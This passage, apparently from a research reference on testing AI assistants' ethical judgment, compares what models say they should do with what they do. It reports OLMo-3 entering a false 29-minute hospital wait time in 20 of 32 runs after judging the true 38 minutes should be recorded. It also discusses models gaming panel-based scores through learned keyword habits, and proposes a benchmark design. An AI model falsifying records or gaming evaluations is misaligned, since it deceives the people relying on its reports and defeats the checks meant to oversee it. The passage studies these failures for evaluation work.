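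| *AgentHabit* (14 models) | Reported asking the user at both stages of a task in 91.4% of responses | Did so 15.9% of the time |

The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. All ten models Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to act, but those tasks also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so the change in format may explain part of the drop.

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison is tighter because the options stay the same. In one scenario, a hospital will earn a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. OLMo-3 judged that an employee should record the true figure of 38 minutes, but in the employee's role it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. The model could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter, and this difference could also create a gap between judgment and action. Reblitz-Richardson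 also tested a version of each scenario without the pressure, and the model acted against its judgment less often in those versions.

Two models built from the same Llama 3.1 weights also differed. Meta's version showed the gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained further, did not. Both models are small, so the rates may not apply to leading ones, but the comparison suggests that a developer should repeat the behaviour test after each round of training.

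Three of Pochampally's models made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time when a written rule determined it. But reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following a written approval rule even when doing so would hurt someone outside the conversation. Some scenarios should therefore include a rule that causes harm when followed.

### Why the score may fail as a training target

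A developer could also reward a model during training for answers that score well. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers already use rubrics this way. Direct evidence on training a model against a panel's votes seems to be lacking, but there are good reasons to expect problems.

A flawed item does limited damage when someone uses the test for diagnosis, because an examiner who reads the answers behind a low score may notice that the panel misread the question. In training, the model is rewarded for repeating the panel's mistake, which may go unnoticed. The model can also learn the panel's habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale or asking for permission whenever the word "permanently" appears. Pochampally's keyword rule shows that a few such habits can earn a respectable score.

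Training would also tend to make the model's answers more uniform, because always giving the panel's most common answer earns the most credit. If 11 of 20 panellists would report the fraud to the board, the model would learn to report it in every such case.

Suppose training raises a model's score from 60 to 80 on the panel that supplied the reward, but only from 60 to 66 on new scenarios with an independent panel. Then 14 of the 20 points gained did not carry over. The other six could come from habits that both panels share, so the developer would also need to see better behaviour in realistic tasks.

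It would be safer to train on actions that nearly everyone considers wrong and on clear cases of missing information, and to keep the contested items for testing. The test items also need to stay private, which is why *MoReBench* holds back half its dilemmas. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, which prevents memorisation but doesn't stop a model from learning habits that work on every task of the same type.

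### A specification for one test

This reference proposes the following design, which nobody has tested. It would compare AI assistants that handle company accounts and find suspected wrongdoing. Developers could use it to find weaknesses, but not as a training reward or as proof that an assistant is safe.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 60 pairs that differ in one fact: 20 with agreed answers, 20 in which one version omits a necessary fact, and 20 contested |
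| Instructions | Every scenario states what the company and the developer allow |
| Possible answers | Continue, ask for permission, request a named fact, report inside the company, report outside it, or stop and explain |
| Panels | Two independent panels, each with ten auditors and ten AI researchers, whose votes stay separate; people affected by such decisions advise on acceptable risks |
| Harm limit | Nine other people rate every answer, including the harm of failing to act; seven ratings of "severe" bar it |
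| Agreed and missing-fact pairs | One mark if the model answers both versions correctly |
| Contested pairs | Partial credit only where written reasons show that panellists read the evidence differently; no credit for votes on conflicts of value |
| Reasons | Short yes-or-no criteria that accept good arguments for any permitted answer |
| Forecast | The model separately predicts how each group of experts voted |
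| Repetition | Ten runs of each scenario, spread over two wordings and two orders of the answers |
| Behaviour | 30 of the pairs also appear as tasks with simulated tools and scripted replies to questions |
| Results | A separate figure for each part, with barred actions listed individually and no total |

The examiner would publish the scores of constant answers, random answers and a keyword rule next to the models' scores. The examiner would withhold and revise any part of the test on which one of these baselines scored close to the models, or on which the two panels ranked the models very differently.

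Two panels of 20 experts would give 4,800 answers. At five minutes each, including a written reason, these would take 400 hours. The harm raters would need about 54 more hours to give 6,480 ratings at 30 seconds each. A score of 60% on the 40 pairs with agreed answers or missing facts would still have a standard error of almost eight points. The test could reveal a serious weakness, but it would need several times as many pairs to rank models with close scores.
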